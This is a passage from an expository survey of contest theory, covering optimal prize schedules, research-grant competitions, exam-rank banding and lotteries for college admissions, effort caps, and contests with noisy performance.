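and the designer maximises it subject to ∫ y(v)·f(v) dv ≤ B.

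The virtual value w(v) combines two effects of a better prize. Suppose 1,000 contestants have types spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the designer raises the worth of the prizes for the ten with types between 0.60 and 0.61 by 0.1. To a contestant of type 0.60, the improvement is worth 0.06. Contestants just below compete for the better prizes until these require 0.06 more effort, so the ten exert 0.6 more in total. But the 390 stronger contestants each exert 0.001 less, because settling for a slightly lower prize has become more attractive. Their effort falls by 0.39, so total effort rises by 0.21.

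The same improvement for the ten contestants with types between 0.40 and 0.41 would raise their total effort by 0.4 and lower the total effort of the 590 contestants above them by 0.59. The designer should therefore give these ten nothing, even if there is money left over. Only types above v*, the type with a virtual value of zero, should get prizes. With evenly spread types, v* is 1/2.

Olszewski and Siegel note that in a large contest, a larger prize has only two effects, encouraging some contestants and discouraging others, which makes the problem manageable. In small contests, the effects are more complicated. They also compare the large-contest problem with Myerson's auction for a single buyer. In the auction, each type's chance of getting the object is separately capped at 100%, whereas in the contest, money spent on one type's prize leaves less for the others.

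The solution below assumes that virtual values rise with type. The best prizes then rise with type too, as they must in a rank-order contest.

### When a prize is worth its face value

Suppose first that h(y) = y, so that contestants are risk-neutral about money. Each unit of prize money for type v then produces w(v) units of effort, regardless of the prize's size. The designer can gain by moving prize money from a weaker contestant to a stronger one who has less than the maximum prize M, until the strongest contestants all have M and the rest have nothing, apart from a possible remainder too small for a full prize. A fraction B/M of the field therefore wins the maximum prize.

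With evenly spread types, each winner exerts effort of M − B, and effort per contestant is B(1 − B/M). If B is 1 and the cap M is 2, half the contestants win a prize and effort per contestant is 0.5. If the cap is 10, a tenth of them win and effort per contestant rises to 0.9. As the cap rises further, the best scheme approaches a single grand prize.

Olszewski and Siegel show that the same division is best when h is convex, meaning that each extra unit of prize money is worth more than the last. The designer then does not need to know the distribution of types or the exact form of h, as long as the budget cannot buy a maximum prize for everyone above v*.

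### When extra prize money is worth less and less

Now suppose that a prize of y is worth √y, so that a prize must be four times as large to be worth twice as much. Types are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the cap is high enough not to matter. The designer's problem is to

maximise ∫ √y(v)·(2v − 1) dv, subject to ∫ y(v) dv = B.

1. A little more prize money for type v raises effort at the rate (2v − 1)/(2√y(v)).
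2. At the best prizes, this rate is the same for everyone who gets a prize. If it were not, the designer could gain by moving money from a type with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Call the common rate λ.
3. Solving for the prize gives y(v) = (2v − 1)²/(4λ²) for types above 1/2, and nothing for the others.
4. These prizes cost 1/(24λ²) per contestant. Setting this equal to B gives λ = 1/√(24B), and so

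y(v) = 6B(2v − 1)².

Type v exerts √(6B)·(v² − 1/4), and effort per contestant is √(6B)/6, or about 0.408√B.

Suppose the designer instead gives equal prizes to the top fraction p of the field. Each prize is B/p, and each winner exerts (1 − p)·√(B/p), so average effort per contestant is (1 − p)·√(pB). This is largest when p is 1/3, at about 0.385√B. The graded prizes produce 6% more effort than the best equal ones. The table compares the two schemes when B is 1.

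| Type | Best prize | Effort | Equal prize | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 3 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 2.16 | 0.96 | 3 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 3.84 | 1.37 | 3 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.84 | 3 | 1.15 |

With equal prizes, the strongest contestants have no reason to do more than the weakest winner. The graded prizes give them a reason to do more, and also bring in contestants with types between 1/2 and 2/3.

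When contestants' types are private and drawn from the same uniform distribution, the best prizes can be calculated exactly even in a small contest. The type of the j-th weakest of n contestants averages j/(n + 1). Each rank's prize is proportional to the square of the virtual value at that average type, or zero if the virtual value is not positive. With ten contestants and a total budget of 10, the prizes are about 4.91, 2.97, 1.52, 0.55 and 0.06, and effort per contestant is 0.369. With 100 contestants and a budget of 100, effort per contestant is 0.404, about 1% below the limit.

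Olszewski and Siegel find the same pattern whenever h is strictly concave, meaning that each extra unit of prize money is worth less than the last. Prizes run without gaps from zero to the highest one awarded, and no two contestants get the same prize unless it is zero or M. If two types got the same prize between zero and M, the designer would gain by moving a little money from the lower type to the higher one, who has the higher virtual value. If there were a gap, the types on either side of it would have almost the same virtual value, but a little extra money would be worth much more to the type just below it, so the designer would gain by moving money down to that type.

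The more slowly extra money loses value, the more of the budget goes to the top. If a prize of y is worth y^0.8 and types are evenly spread, type v gets 12B(2v − 1)⁵, so the top prize is 12 times the average. If the prize is worth y^0.25 instead, the top prize is only about 4.7 times the average.

In these examples, half the field gets a prize because the first bit of prize money is extremely valuable to everyone. Fewer contestants get prizes if the first bit has limited value. For example, if a prize of y is worth ln(1 + y) and B is 1/8, only the top quarter get prizes, which rise with rank from 0 to 1. If B is 9/16, the top three-eighths get prizes.

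### Risk and the cap on prizes

The shape of h affects the best division of prizes because it determines whether the next unit of prize money does more good added to a large prize or given to someone with a smaller one. Economists usually use a concave h to describe people who dislike risk and a convex h for people who like it. But Olszewski and Siegel reject the explanation that graded prizes suit cautious contestants by making the contest less risky, because in a large contest almost everyone is nearly certain which prize they will get.

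Attitudes to risk do not affect the best division of prizes when the budget is large relative to the cap and the cost per unit of effort is constant. If the designer can afford to give M to everyone above v*, the best scheme is to do so, whatever the form of h, and leave any remaining money unspent. The designer then restricts the number of prizes much as a monopolist restricts sales.

In the square-root example with B equal to 1, the top prize without a cap is 6, so a cap above 6 has no effect. Olszewski and Siegel derive the best prizes for lower caps, with the following results.

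| Cap | Best prizes | Effort per contestant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | Top half get prizes from 0 to 6 | 0.408 |
| 3 | Top quarter get 3, next quarter get prizes from 0 to 3 | 0.397 |
| 2 | Top half get 2 | 0.354 |
| 1 | Top half get 1, and half the budget stays unspent | 0.250 |

Some agencies limit the size of their awards, but the cap is also needed mathematically. Risk-neutral contestants respond best to the largest prizes the designer can offer, so without a cap no scheme would be best in the limit. For risk-averse contestants, Olszewski and Siegel show that a cap makes no difference once it is high enough, provided that the value of an extra unit of prize money falls toward zero as prizes grow.

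If virtual values do not always rise with type, contestants who dislike risk may get identical prizes below the cap, and the best scheme for those who like risk may include one intermediate prize size.

### Changing the contestants, the budget or the goal

In the two-person contest with values of 1 and 1/2, doubling the stronger contestant's value lowered total effort, because the weaker one gave up more often. Olszewski and Siegel prove that in a large contest, a stronger field always produces more effort, whatever the prizes. This happens because contestants compete with others of similar ability. Moving up one step in the list of prizes takes as much effort as the step is worth to the type at that position. In a stronger field, each position is held by a higher type, so each step takes more effort.

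Suppose that in the square-root example each contestant's type is the higher of two draws from the even distribution. If the prizes stay the same, effort per contestant rises from 0.408√B to 0.498√B. The designer can raise it to 0.524√B by adjusting the prizes to the new distribution of types. Two thirds of the contestants then get a prize, and the top prize falls from 6B to about 3.6B.

Olszewski and Siegel show that certain improvements in the field of contestants, including this one, always make the best division of prizes more equal when h is strictly concave and the cost per unit of effort is constant. Each type also gets a smaller prize than before. For example, the prize for type 0.8 falls from 2.16B to about 1.2B, since more contestants of high ability now share the same budget. As types bunch together near the top, the best division approaches equal prizes. This fits Amihai Glazer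 and Refael Hassin's 1988 result that the best scheme for n identical contestants gives equal prizes to all but one.

If the cost per unit of effort is constant, a larger budget never reduces anyone's prize. The designer can also use the rate λ to choose the budget, because λ measures how much effort per contestant the next unit of budget buys. If a unit of effort is worth one unit of money to the designer, the designer should increase the budget until λ falls to 1. In the square-root example, this happens when B is 1/24.

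The method also works for a designer who cares only about the best performers, as the organisers of a mathematics olympiad might. If only the effort of the top 5% counts, the whole budget should go to them, because prizes for others would let the top 5% ease off. In the square-root example, the smallest of these prizes is about 81% as large as the largest. As the group that counts shrinks, the money available for each member grows until all get the maximum prize. Olszewski and Siegel show that this happens whatever the contestants' attitude to risk, if marginal costs of effort stay between two positive bounds. They do not use the method for a designer who wants only the single best entry, because the limit describes large groups of contestants.

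### When effort becomes harder or easier

With other cost functions, the generalised virtual value J(v) that Zhang used for small contests takes the place of w(v). All types with prizes between zero and M must satisfy

h′(y(v))·J(v) = λ.

Unlike in Zhang's contests, the designer can move money freely between types, as long as no prize exceeds the cap and the total stays within the budget.

Rising marginal costs of effort favour graded prizes even if contestants are risk-neutral. Suppose prizes jumped from nothing to a large amount. Contestants just above the jump would be working hard, so an extra unit of cost would produce little more effort from them. Contestants just below would be doing nothing, so the same unit would produce more. The designer would therefore gain by moving some prize money from the first group to the second. Olszewski and Siegel show that rising marginal costs favour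 graded prizes even when the budget is large. If marginal costs are constant, a designer with a large budget should award only prizes of the maximum size.

If the first bit of effort barely lowers a contestant's utility, almost every contestant should get a prize. For example, when effort x lowers utility by x², a prize worth only 0.01 to a contestant can induce an effort of 0.1. For a very small prize, this gain outweighs the effort lost from higher types, for whom extra effort is already burdensome.

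Olszewski and Siegel find that if marginal costs fall instead of rising, and contestants are risk-neutral, the budget should again go to as many maximum prizes as it can buy. When marginal costs rise but contestants like risk, the two effects conflict and there is no general answer.

The results for rising marginal costs need a stronger condition than rising virtual values, because J depends on effort, which depends on the prizes. This stronger condition always holds if higher types are at least as common as lower ones.

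### A research-grant competition

Olszewski and Siegel illustrate rising marginal costs with a funding agency that ranks research proposals by quality and wants the highest total quality. Researchers are risk-neutral, their types are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a proposal of quality x costs its author x². With no effective cap, the solution follows from the condition on J:

1. Let q(v) = 1/(2x(v)), the quality that an extra unit of cost produces from type v. Since h′ is 1, the condition is v·q(v) − ∫ q(t) dt = λ, where the integral runs over all types t above v.
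2. Differentiating gives v·q′(v) + 2q(v) = 0. The solution that fits the original condition is q(v) = λ/v², so x(v) = v²/(2λ).
3. For type v to choose its own prize, a slightly larger one must cost exactly what it is worth, so v·y′(v) = 2x(v)·x′(v) = v³/λ². The smallest prize is zero, because a guaranteed payment would produce no effort. Therefore y(v) = v³/(3λ²).
4. These prizes cost 1/(12λ²) per researcher. Setting this equal to B gives y(v) = 4Bv³ and x(v) = √(3B)·v².

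Everyone above type 0 gets something, but the bottom quarter of researchers get only 0.4% of the money. The top quarter get 68%, and the median researcher gets half the average grant. If five researchers share a budget of 1, B is 1/5 and the formula gives 4v³/5, which equals the expected prize in the best contest that Zhang found for five contestants with private types.

Average quality under the graded scheme is √(B/3), or about 0.577√B. If the agency instead gives equal grants to a fraction p of researchers, average quality is √(p(1 − p)B). This is highest when half of them get a grant, at 0.5√B, so the graded scheme is 15% better than the best equal one. It is 33% better than equal grants for the top quarter, a share Olszewski and Siegel choose because it resembles the success rate at the social science directorate of the National Science Foundation, which funded 1,042 of 4,284 proposals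 in 2015. Giving equal grants to half of researchers instead of a quarter would achieve nearly half of that 33% gain. If no grant may exceed 2B, a third of researchers should get the maximum, and the graded scheme's advantage over the best equal one falls to 11%.

Olszewski and Siegel suggest that many real contests should offer more prizes and make them more unequal. For research grants, they limit this advice to fields such as economics, where a project can often go ahead without funding. A project that needs expensive equipment gains nothing from a tiny grant, and the agency may care only about the quality of the proposals it funds.

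The agency's objective also leaves out the cost of writing proposals. Under the graded scheme, this cost averages 0.6B per researcher, which is three quarters of what the grants are worth to them. Giving equal grants to the top quarter instead raises the cost to 0.75B and lowers average quality. But the best equal scheme costs researchers only 0.5B each, so an agency that also cared about their time might prefer it to the graded one.

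## Reducing wasted effort in college admissions

In Brazil, China, Russia, South Korea and Turkey, a national exam commonly decides which college a student enters. *Retaking in High Stakes Exams* (Krishna, Lychagin and Frisancho, 2017) reports that South Korean applicants spent almost $18 billion on preparation schools in 2013. Much of this preparation is rote learning and practice in test-taking, which can move one student ahead of another but can't create more seats at good colleges.

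The designers in the previous sections mostly wanted effort, but here the designer wants students to be better off, and effort makes them worse off. *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the authorities publish only broad bands of exam ranks instead of exact ranks. Within each band, a fair lottery allocates the seats that the band's students would have received under exact ranks. The exam and the seats stay the same, and a higher band always leads to better seats. Some students can expect a worse college than before, but they may still gain because they no longer have to work so hard.

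### Comparing every student's payoff

Suppose a seat of value y is worth v·y to a student of type v. In the limit of a large contest, the payoff formula depends only on who gets which seat:

V(v) = ∫₀ᵛ y(t) dt,

where y(t) is the value of the seat that type t gets. To compare two ways of assigning seats, the designer therefore only has to compare two integrals for each type. The cost of effort doesn't appear in either.

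This makes it possible to look for Pareto improvements, changes that help some students and hurt none. Suppose the authorities pool all types between a and b into one band, and let ȳ be the average value of the band's seats.

1. Types below a get the same seats as before, so their payoffs don't change.
2. Inside the band, payoffs now grow with type at the constant rate ȳ. Before, they grew at the rate y(t), which was below ȳ for the weaker types in the band and above it for the stronger ones. A student's gain from pooling therefore starts at zero at type a, rises, and then falls.
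3. Above b, payoffs grow at the same rate as before, so everyone there gains or loses exactly as much as type b.
4. Nobody loses, therefore, if type b doesn't lose. The condition is

ȳ ≥ (1/(b − a)) · ∫ y(t) dt, where the integral runs from a to b.

Both sides average the seats in the band, but the left counts every student equally, while the right counts every type equally, however many students have it. Pooling tends to help everyone when the band contains more students near its top than near its bottom. Strong students are willing to work hard for the band's better seats, so ending the competition saves a lot of effort when there are many strong students.

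For example, suppose the seats' values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the authorities pool all types below 1/2. The table shows payoffs before and after pooling for three populations. In the even population, types are evenly spread between 0 and 1. In the strong population, each student's type is the higher of two draws from this even distribution, and in the weak population it is the lower.

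| Population | Students in the band | Type 0.25 | Type 0.5 | Type 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 0.031 → 0.063 | 0.125 → 0.125 | 0.281 → 0.281 |
| Strong | 25% | 0.005 → 0.031 | 0.042 → 0.063 | 0.141 → 0.161 |
| Weak | 75% | 0.057 → 0.094 | 0.208 → 0.188 | 0.422 → 0.401 |

Students in the band stop working in all three cases. In the strong population, a student of type 1/2 prefers the lottery to their old seat and workload, so they are less eager to escape the band. The effort needed to escape therefore falls, and all the stronger students get their old seats with less work. In the weak population, a student of this type prefers their old seat and workload to the lottery, so the effort needed to escape rises and the stronger students have to work more.

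### Choosing the bands

The best bands depend on the shape of F, the function that gives the share of students at or below each type. A string stretched tightly over the graph of F would follow the graph where it bends downwards and run straight across any dips. Krishna and colleagues prove that some set of bands is a Pareto improvement if and only if the string has a straight stretch over which students get different seats. If higher types are always rarer than lower ones, as in the weak population, the string has no straight stretch, and any bands that help some students will hurt others.

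Pooling the types under each straight stretch hurts nobody, whatever the colleges are worth, as long as all students rank them the same way. If there are finitely many stretches, it is also the best policy that guarantees this. The authorities can therefore choose it without knowing how much better one college is than another.

If the authorities do know this, they may be able to go further. When a band leaves the stronger students better off, as in the strong population, the authorities can widen it until that gain is used up, which helps the weakest students most. A gain from a low band can also offset a loss from a higher one, so a policy with several bands may help everyone even if one of them fails the test on its own.

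Lotteries could also mix seats that are not next to each other in the ranking. Suppose there are equal numbers of seats worth 1, 3, 4 and 6. The authorities could offer seats worth 1 or 4 to students below the median and seats worth 3 or 6 to those above it. Some high scorers would then get a worse college than some low scorers, which Krishna and colleagues expect to be controversial. They prove that such mixtures can produce a Pareto improvement only where bands can too.

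These results concern a student's prospects before the lottery. After the lottery, some students will end up at a worse college than their exact rank would have earned them. The approximation theorem also doesn't rule out tiny losses in a real contest.

### Estimates for Turkey

Krishna and colleagues applied the theory to data on Turkish applicants. *Retaking in High Stakes Exams* describes the data, a random sample of 42,731 science-track students who took the 2002 exam. Dropping incomplete records and students already at university left that paper with 31,554 students, more than half of whom had taken the exam before.

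The data contain neither the value of a seat nor a student's type, so Krishna and colleagues inferred both from behaviour:

1. Students can accept a seat or wait a year and retake the exam. They retake more often when a slightly higher rank would bring a much better seat, so retaking rates reveal how the value of seats rises with rank.
2. Before the exam, students choose a public, private or selective high school, with or without extra preparatory courses. Krishna and colleagues estimated how much each of these six options raises scores, and then found the costs that would explain how many students choose each one.
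3. They assumed that every student aims for the score with the greatest value net of cost. A student's score then reveals their type.

The string over the graph of F is straight only for types below 0.09, on a scale where the highest type is 1. About 52% of students fall in this range, and pooling them would be a Pareto improvement whatever the seats are worth. With the estimated seat values, the band can include up to about 63% of students without making anyone worse off. The 63% band helps the weakest students more than any other Pareto improvement that uses bands. In the simulation, it raises the average payoff by 32% overall and by 83% for students in the band, and leaves everyone else's payoff unchanged.

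The percentages depend on how one compares students. The simulation assumes that a given seat is worth the same to everyone and that types differ only in their cost of effort. Comparing students another way would change the 32% figure, but not the conclusion that nobody is worse off.

The estimates show that real data can satisfy the condition for a Pareto improvement, but the study did not include a trial of the policy by an exam authority. The types come from a model in which students control their scores exactly and take the exam once. In the online appendices to *Pareto Improvements*, Krishna and colleagues reran the simulation with luck in the scores and the option to retake the exam. Students at every initial level of ability, including the strongest, still gained on average. These averages are taken over luck and personal differences in cost, so they don't rule out losses for particular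 students. The sample is also limited to one track, where competition for seats is unusually strong.

Banning retakes could also reduce effort. Using the same data, *Retaking in High Stakes Exams* estimates that a ban would make all students better off on average before they know their scores, and about 80% of them better off afterwards. A ban would reduce the number of applicants each year, so the score needed to get into any given college would fall.

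### A laboratory experiment

Krishna and colleagues tested whether students would respond to a lottery as the theory predicts. They recruited subjects through the online platform Prolific in March 2022, and 602 completed the experiment. Each subject had one of eleven ability levels and could spend tokens on "virtual study materials" to enter one of ten colleges. Better colleges awarded more tokens but required more spending to enter, especially from subjects with low ability. Everyone played two rounds in random order. One had ten separate colleges, and in the other anyone who spent nothing entered a lottery for the six worst.

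At an ability level of 0.06, for example, a subject's best choice without the lottery was a college that paid 30 tokens and cost 14, for a profit of 16. The lottery cost nothing and paid 25 tokens on average. At an ability level of 0.12, a subject could make a profit of 28 in either round by entering the fourth-best college, so they should have ignored the lottery.

The lottery round raised total profits by 18.9%, close to the predicted 20%. Low-ability subjects gained 70.5%, slightly more than the predicted 65.7%. High-ability subjects were predicted to be unaffected but lost about 1.7%, because many subjects at the 0.12 level chose the lottery. The share of subjects at that level who made the predicted choice was 89.5% without the lottery but only 36.8% with it.

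Krishna and colleagues doubt that this was a mistake, since subjects at the neighbouring level of 0.10 behaved as predicted. When the researchers replaced the lottery with a sure payment of 25 tokens, subjects at the 0.12 level also made the predicted choice. The researchers suggest that some people like to leave a difficult choice to chance. These subjects could have kept their earlier choice, so the lottery may not have made them worse off by their own standards. The evidence on this point is thin, because the main analysis includes only subjects whose choices in a separate task suggested that they were risk-neutral. They were a little over a third of the total, and the two percentages would fit a group of just 19 people.

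The experiment tested only part of the theory. Subjects didn't compete with one another, because the researchers fixed the cost of each college in advance using the theory's predictions. The results therefore show that most people choose sensibly from a known schedule of prizes, but they don't show that competition among students would produce it. The stakes were also small, with an average payment of $4.

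### Capping effort

The authorities could also cap effort directly at some level K. *Bid caps in large contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2019) studies such caps with the same approximation. Types below some v* behave as if there were no cap. All higher types exert exactly K, and a lottery divides the top prizes among them. The effort-to-prize schedule is unchanged up to the effort of type v*, then flat until K, where it jumps to the average of the top prizes. Type v* is indifferent between its old effort and K, which determines the size of the gap between them.

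Suppose types and prizes are evenly spread between 0 and 1, each unit of effort lowers a contestant's payoff by one unit, and effort is capped at 0.3. Then v* is 0.6, and everyone with a type above it gets a prize worth 0.8 on average.

| Type | Effort, no cap | Effort, cap | Payoff, no cap | Payoff, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.300 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
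| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 0.340 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.300 | 0.405 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In this example, the cap leaves nobody worse off. Contestants of type 0.7 work harder than before because the cap gives them a chance at the best prizes. The strongest contestants work less but can no longer be sure of winning those prizes.

A cap gives each type the same expected prize as a band that covers everyone above v*, so the same test shows who gains. In the weak population, a cap that affects types above 1/2 lowers the strongest type's payoff from 0.667 to 0.646. Under the Turkish estimates, the string has no straight stretch above type 0.09, so a cap that affected only students above that level would also hurt the strongest of them.

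However, a cap always lowers the total cost of effort. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, proves this with a short argument. Without a cap, type v* doesn't want to copy any higher type, so each higher type's effort must cost at least as much as type v* would be willing to bear for that type's prize. Averaged over all the higher types, the amount type v* would be willing to bear equals the cost of K, because type v* is indifferent between its old effort and the lottery. The cost of K is therefore no more than the higher types' average cost without the cap.

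A cap on effort also lowers total effort if each unit of effort costs the same as the last or less. If each unit costs more than the last, a cap can raise total effort. In one of Olszewski and Siegel's examples, half the contestants can win identical prizes worth 1, types are evenly spread, and each unit of effort costs 1 up to an effort of 1/4 and 4 beyond that. Without a cap, the top half each exert effort of 5/16. With a cap of 1/4, the top two thirds each exert effort of 1/4. Average effort rises from 0.156 to 0.167, its average cost falls from 0.25 to 0.167, and nobody is worse off. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, had found a similar pattern among contestants with private information.

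Caps can have different effects in small contests. Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in 1998 that a cap can raise total effort even when each unit of effort costs the same. If two contestants value a prize at 8 and 2, their total effort averages 1.25 without a cap. With a cap just below 1, the weaker contestant no longer gives up, and both exert the maximum, for a total of almost 2. In a large contest, where everyone faces nearly the same competition, a slightly lower cap changes behaviour only slightly.

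A flexible cap, which makes effort more burdensome instead of forbidding it, doesn't help contestants in the limit. They still get the same prizes, so the payoff formula gives them the same payoffs. If every unit of effort becomes twice as burdensome, everyone exerts half as much and bears the same total burden. This may explain why some restrictions on preparation disappoint. South Korea ordered preparation schools to close by 10 p.m., but some moved into residential buildings or blacked out their windows. A rule that people can evade with some difficulty works like a flexible cap, so in the model students would study less but be no better off.

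Whether a rigid or a flexible cap is better depends on the designer's aim and on the contest. *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests* (Fu, Wu and Zhu, 2023) studies contests where luck also matters and the designer values both total effort and the revenue from taxing it. In these contests, some flexible cap is always better than a rigid one.

### Useful preparation and the needs of colleges

Preparation may teach students something worth knowing, which is a serious objection to the Turkish policy because 63% of students would have no exam-related reason to prepare under it. Krishna and colleagues reply that their model already subtracts any direct benefit of preparing from the cost of effort. They think the model best suits cramming, and is less suitable for countries where admission depends on school performance or on other activities that are valuable in themselves. They also cite a study of American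 admissions by Bodoh-Creed and Hickman, which allows for productive effort but finds that, for most students, most effort is wasted.

This reply only partly answers the objection in the Turkish case. The estimated costs include those of attending private and selective high schools, which do more than prepare students for an exam. Krishna and colleagues infer these costs from students' choices, so the estimates already account for benefits that students recognized, but not for benefits they overlooked or benefits to other people, such as future employers.

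Colleges may also need fine rankings to choose students who can cope with their courses. A band covering 63% of applicants would give very different colleges the same mix of students. Krishna and colleagues address one part of this problem, the effect of students on each other. If each student raises or lowers the value of a college for all their classmates by an amount that depends on the student's type, the designer can add the average effect to the value of the seat, and the test for a Pareto improvement still works. They acknowledge that other kinds of peer effect could lead to different results. The model treats colleges only as prizes and doesn't count their interests, so a policy that is a Pareto improvement for students may still harm colleges.

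The lottery could cause further harm if students disagree about which colleges are best. A student who wants to study near home might draw a seat across the country, even though another student in the same band would gladly swap. Krishna and colleagues accept that students' rankings often differ, but they assume a common ranking because their method needs one. Without it, a higher type would not necessarily choose a higher score, and the assortative allocation would no longer describe who gets which seat.

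## Large contests in which performance is noisy

In the large contests described so far, more effort always meant a higher rank. But an exam score also depends on which questions come up, and a grant decision also depends on who reviews the proposal. In such contests, contestants choose only their effort, and luck also affects their measured performance and therefore their rank.

### A threshold that nobody can move

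Suppose the best quarter of performances win identical prizes. With four contestants, winning means beating the best of three rivals, whose luck is unpredictable. In a very large field, good and bad luck largely cancel out, just as random choices of effort do in large contests without noise. Economists simplify this by assuming a continuum, an infinitely large field in which each contestant is negligible. The performance needed to win is then a fixed number s that no single contestant can change. Each contestant only needs to consider how likely their own luck is to lift their performance above s.

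The threshold still depends on the efforts of the whole field. Suppose performance is effort plus luck, and luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with a scale of 1. If half the field exerts effort 1 and the other half exerts effort 2, the threshold is about 2.66. Contestants in the first group win 16% of the time and those in the second win 34% of the time, which averages to 25%, the share of the field that can win.

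Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, ask which contests work like this. Let W(x, μ) be the chance of winning with effort x when μ is the distribution of effort in the field. They prove that W comes from random performance and a threshold if and only if it satisfies five conditions:

- The chance of winning changes smoothly, without jumps, as the contestant's own effort changes.
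- It also changes without jumps as one distribution of effort gradually replaces another.
- It rises with the contestant's effort and approaches 100% for very high effort.
- It approaches zero if everyone else's effort grows without limit.
- If a change in the field lowers the chance of winning at one effort level, it lowers the chance at every other level too.

The result depends mostly on the last condition, called co-monotonicity. In the example, if the weaker half also starts to exert an effort of 2, the chance of winning falls from 34% to 25% with an effort of 2 and from 16% to 11% with an effort of 1. All contestants therefore agree on which field is tougher, so a single number can describe a field's toughness and serve as the threshold. A contest with separate divisions for low and high efforts would violate the condition, because tougher competition in the lower division would not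 affect anyone in the upper one.

If luck is added to effort, two stronger conditions must also hold. First, nobody's chance changes when everyone raises their effort by the same amount. Second, if two contestants in different fields have equal chances, their chances stay equal when all their opponents raise their effort by the same amount.

Azrieli and Chambers criticise attempts to extend the ratio form to a continuum, because the resulting "chances" can exceed 100%. For example, if a quarter of the field can win and each contestant's chance is proportional to their effective effort, someone with five times the average effective effort would have a 125% chance of winning.

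### How much effort identical contestants make

Now suppose that all contestants are identical and risk-neutral, each prize is worth V, and a fraction k of the field wins. Let f be the density of luck, and let z be the level of luck that a fraction k of contestants exceed. If everyone exerts x, the threshold is x + z. A small increase in effort then turns a loss into a win with a probability proportional to f(z), so at the best choice

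c′(x) = V·f(z).

With a budget of B per contestant, V is B/k and the right-hand side becomes B·f(z)/k. The ratio f(z)/k is the hazard rate of luck, which compares the number of contestants right at the threshold with the number above it. If luck is normally distributed, the hazard rate rises with z, so fewer and larger prizes produce more effort, as long as the formula still describes an equilibrium.

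When luck has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, the top performers owe their rank mostly to luck, and a little more effort hardly changes a contestant's chance of joining them. For the Cauchy distribution, a standard example with very heavy tails, the hazard rate is highest when about 37% of contestants win. Azrieli and Chambers also show that when luck is symmetric, giving prizes to more than half the field is never best.

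The formula implies that contestants exert more effort when there is less noise, but it fails when noise is too low. Azrieli and Chambers conclude in a 2024 draft that contestants may spend more in total than the prizes are worth if the prizes are large. This cannot happen in equilibrium, because contestants could do better by staying out.

### When measurement is too accurate

*The Limits of Meritocracy* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2018) studies contests in which the noise becomes that small. In its model, luck multiplies effort rather than adding to it. Suppose a quarter of the field wins prizes worth 1, effort x lowers a contestant's payoff by x², and the logarithm of the luck factor follows a logistic distribution with scale σ.

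If everyone takes part, raising effort by 1% raises the chance of winning by 0.01 × 3/(16σ) and the cost by about 0.02x². Setting these two increases equal gives x² = 3/(32σ). Effort rises as σ falls, until it reaches 1/2 at σ = 0.375. An effort of 1/2 costs 1/4, which equals the value of a one-in-four chance of the prize. At this noise level, half of all contestants have a luck factor between 0.66 and 1.51.

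With any less noise, competition would push effort above 1/2 and the payoff below zero if everyone took part, so some contestants drop out. Those who remain win with probability 1 − 2σ and exert effort √(1 − 2σ). When σ is 0.1, 31% of the field takes part. These contestants exert 0.89 each, but average effort across the whole field is 0.28.

Since payoffs are now zero, the total cost of effort equals the total value of the prizes, whatever the noise. If each unit of effort costs more than the last, total effort is highest when everyone exerts the same amount. Reducing noise below 0.375 concentrates effort among fewer people, which lowers the total. If each unit of effort costs the same, this concentration doesn't affect the total, so all noise levels at or below the critical one produce the same total effort.

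Morgan and colleagues also find that noisier contests should have fewer, larger prizes. In the example, the critical noise level is (1 − k)/2, where k is the share of contestants who win prizes. Giving a tenth of contestants prizes worth 2.5 keeps the budget the same and raises the critical level to 0.45. At that noise level, these prizes produce effort of 1/2, while the original ones produce about 0.46.

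### Why two steps are enough

Morgan and colleagues vary the accuracy of the ranking but always reward the best performances. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) lets the designer choose the allocation rule, which sets the chance of winning a prize at each level of effort or performance. This chance cannot fall as performance rises, and the rule must award prizes to a fraction k of contestants.

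The solution uses extreme points, which are the members of a set that are not averages of other members. The extreme points of a triangle, for example, are its corners. If the designer's score is linear, the score of an average of two rules is the average of their scores. That can't be higher than the score of the better rule, so at least one of the best rules is an extreme point.

Without a budget, the extreme points are the rules with a single cutoff, where everybody above the cutoff wins and nobody below it does. Any other rule is an average of these. For instance, suppose a rule gives contestants a 30% chance of winning if they score between a low cutoff and a high one, and a certain win if they score above the high one. The designer could get the same chances by using only the low cutoff with probability 30% and only the high one with probability 70%.

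The budget cuts through this set as a straight line cuts through a polygon. New corners appear where the line crosses an edge between two old corners. An extreme rule that meets the budget is therefore an average of at most two single-cutoff rules and has at most two steps. Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, prove a more general result for functions of several variables, in which m linear constraints allow up to m + 1 steps.

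Suppose a foundation can fund half its applicants, who form four equal groups by performance. It values funding these groups at 0, 3, 1 and 5, from the lowest performers to the highest. Funding the top two groups gives a score of 6. Funding the top group for certain and the next two by a lottery with even odds gives 5 + ½(3 + 1) = 7. The lottery rule is an average of two cutoffs, one that funds only the top group and one that funds the top three.

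One cutoff is enough if the value of funding someone always rises with effort. If that value always falls, everyone should have the same chance, because the rule is not allowed to favour lower performance. Valvassori Bolgè compares the two-step rule with that of the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funds proposals above a line, rejects those below it, and may use a lottery for those on it.

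### When effort responds to the rule

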